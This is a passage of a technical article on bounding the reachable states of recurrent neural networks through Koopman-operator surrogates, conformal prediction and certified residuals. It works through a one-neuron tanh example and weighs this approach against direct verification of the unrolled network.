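The probability is over the random choice of both the calibration runs and the new run, so coverage for a particular set of calibration runs can be lower than the stated probability. The largest of 100 scores has about a 5% chance of lying below the 97th percentile of all scores, in which case the error bound fails on more than 3% of new runs.

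The guarantee also does not hold for each starting state individually. The surrogate 0.60 + 0.39h of the one-neuron network h → tanh(2h) is accurate on [0.5, 1] and wrong for every negative start. If one start in 10,000 is negative, 100 calibration runs will almost certainly include none. The 99% guarantee is still true, but the sets miss every trajectory that starts below zero. Someone who chooses inputs to break the network will look for such cases.

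With a trained network, at least the failure probability can be very small. A million runs of 100 steps are enough data for a failure probability of about one in a million, and they take about 6.5 × 10¹² multiplications in a 256-unit tanh network. The runs must follow the same distribution as those in the network's actual use.

### A margin for states that nobody sampled

Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) aim for a deterministic guarantee in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*. For each number of steps, they compute the range of the surrogate's errors over all recorded trajectories and add it to the reachable set. They then add a margin of Lδ/2 for unsampled states, where L bounds how fast the next state changes with the current one and δ is the largest distance from any reachable state to its nearest sample. In tests on two simulated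 systems and a small robot car, each with two or three state variables, the sets were smaller than those from existing methods.

The margin is too small to prove that the reachable sets bound what the network does. Two states a distance δ apart can have successors Lδ apart, which is twice the margin. The surrogate's errors also compound over many steps, but the method adds the margin only once to each set.

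The one-neuron network provides a counterexample. If the samples are the fixed points 0 and 0.9575, the surrogate K = 1 fits them perfectly for any number of steps. A trajectory from 0.1 stays within 0.375 of a sample, and L is 2, so the margin is 0.375. Every computed set is then [−0.275, 0.475], but the network reaches 0.636 at the third step. Even the full margin of 0.75 would miss the final state. A valid method would bound the one-step residual between samples and let that bound accumulate from step to step. Naderi and colleagues also estimate L and δ from the data, which would weaken the guarantee even if the margin were correct.

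### Proving a bound on the one-step error

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a neural-network verifier to prove that a neural network N stays within ε of a known map f at every state of a region. They divide the region into boxes and treat each box as follows:

1. Replace f with its linearization at the centre of the box, plus a remainder that provably covers the difference.
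2. If the remainder is wider than ε, halve the box along the coordinate that contributes most to it.
3. Otherwise, ask a verifier whether N can differ from this enclosure of f by ε or more anywhere in the box.
4. If the answer is no, the box is certified. If the verifier returns a state, compute f there exactly. The state is either a real violation or a false alarm, and a false alarm leads to another split.

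The method handles each output separately, and coordinates that affect an output only linearly need few splits or none. It certified a spacecraft model with seven inputs in 95 seconds. An earlier method based on dReal did not finish within an hour.

In their Koopman experiment, one network lifts the state, a matrix advances the lifted state, and another network maps it back, predicting 50 successive states. The system has two variables and the same structure as the parabola example, so a dictionary of three observables would have been exact. With ε set to 0.1, the verifier certified 99.03% of a square region of side 1 in 163 seconds. It also found 29 violations, all from two starting states near a corner. The average squared error on validation data was only 0.002 and did not reveal these violations.

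Another experiment is closer to the recurrent-network case because the map f was itself a network, trained to predict the three variables of the chaotic Lorenz system. It had five layers of 1,024 neurons. Mathiesen and colleagues verified that a much smaller network stayed within 0.6 of f on a region 60 units wide in each direction. This took 89 hours and required processing about 3.5 million boxes, even though the state had only three coordinates.

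### The complete chain for a recurrent network

Nobody appears to have verified a trained recurrent network through a Koopman surrogate. The parts of such a proof exist, however, and they fit together as follows:

1. Choose a region R of hidden states and fit K to states sampled from it, with the constant and the coordinates in the dictionary.
2. Certify a set E that contains the one-step residual Ψ(F(h)) − Ψ(h)K for every h in R.
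3. Enclose the lifted initial states in a set S₀.
4. Multiply the current set by K and add E to get the next one, Sₜ₊₁ = SₜK + E.
5. Read the range of each coordinate from the new set and check that it lies within R. If it does not, stop, because the residual bound no longer applies.
6. Apply the network's output layer to the sets and compare the result with the property to be proved.

If the network receives inputs, the residual bound must hold for every allowed input, and step 4 must also add the inputs' effect. By induction, Sₜ contains the network's true lifted state as long as the check in step 5 has succeeded so far.

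The one-neuron network is small enough to do this by hand. On R = [0.5, 1], the residual of the surrogate 0.60 + 0.39h lies between −0.034 and 0.013. Suppose the state starts between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Step | Network | Surrogate alone | Surrogate with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.834 to 0.885 | 0.834 to 0.873 | 0.800 to 0.886 |
| 2 | 0.931 to 0.944 | 0.925 to 0.940 | 0.878 to 0.959 |
| 3 | 0.953 to 0.955 | 0.961 to 0.967 | 0.908 to 0.987 |
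| Long run | 0.9575 | 0.984 | 0.928 to 1 |

The sets always contain the network's true states when the residual is included. Without it, they miss some of the states at the first time step and all of them from the third on. The check in step 5 is needed even in this small example, because at the fifth time step the upper end of the set would pass 1 and leave R. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the analyst can cut the set off there and continue.

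### Where the chain breaks with 256 units

Certifying the residual is the first obstacle for a dictionary of nonlinear observables. Dividing the region into boxes took 89 hours for a three-coordinate state, and in a recurrent network every output depends nonlinearly on nearly every coordinate.

A plain tanh network with the constant and the raw state as dictionary doesn't need such a division. The next value of each unit is tanh(u), where u is a single weighted sum of the hidden state, so one can divide the range of u into short intervals instead. On each interval, tanh lies between its two end values and the surrogate's prediction is linear in the state, so two linear programs bound the difference from above and below. With 1,000 intervals per unit, a network of 256 units requires about half a million small linear programs. This method doesn't work for GRUs and LSTMs, because their gates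 multiply several nonlinear functions together.

The certified residual may be far too large to use, though. In a network with random recurrent weights of standard deviation 1/16, no bias and states spread uniformly over the box from −1 to 1, the fitted K is about 0.79 times the weight matrix, and its typical error per unit is about 0.07. But at the worst corner of the box, where a unit's pre-activation u is about 12.8, the surrogate predicts about 10 and the network's next value is almost exactly 1. The certified bound has to cover that corner, so it is about 9, even though the unit's value never exceeds 1.

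A smaller region reduces the residual, but the reachable sets must stay inside it. Suppose the weights are reduced by a tenth, so that small displacements eventually die out, and the network is linearized at zero. If the region and the residual set are both boxes, the accumulated residual in one coordinate can reach about 116 times the one-step bound over a long run. The check in step 5 then succeeds only if the region extends less than about 0.004 from zero in each coordinate. If it extends 0.003, the initial states must lie within about 0.0001 of zero. Regions shaped to fit the dynamics would allow larger sets but would make certification harder.

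Residuals accumulate more when the network has long memory, because they never shrink in a direction that K preserves. The reachable sets also cannot stay small if the initial states lie in two neighbouring basins of attraction.

### Verifying the network directly

The alternative is to unroll the recurrent network into a feedforward network by copying the update map once per time step. For ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can then answer the question exactly, using a binary variable for every neuron that could be either active or zero. A network with 256 units run for 100 steps could need 25,600 of these variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. Tanh has no exact encoding of this kind, so one has to bound it with piecewise linear functions.

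Faster verifiers carry linear bounds through the unrolled network, and these bounds loosen with every step. A certified surrogate in the raw state works similarly but uses the same linear bounds at every step. A direct verifier can compute new bounds at each step for the states the network can occupy then, so its bounds are usually tighter. In the one-neuron example, direct interval bounds give the exact sets in the "Network" column because tanh is increasing. The surrogate's advantage is that the analyst certifies the residual once and can then cover thousands of steps by matrix multiplication.

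Computing reachable sets with a surrogate can be much faster than with a direct neural-network verifier, though the published running times are for simulated vehicles, not recurrent networks. For a 12-variable quadcopter over 200 steps, *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* reports 2,153 seconds for the direct verifier and 0.7 seconds for the surrogate with conformal prediction. For a unicycle, the times were 52 and 0.3 seconds. The surrogate's sets were also smaller for both vehicles, but they are guaranteed to contain only 99% of random trajectories, while the direct verifier's sets contain every trajectory.

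Unrolling cannot bound runs of unlimited length, and the surrogate's reachable sets help only if they stop growing while still inside R. Checking whether a candidate set is invariant under F avoids both problems, and the surrogate's reachable sets can help us choose the candidate.
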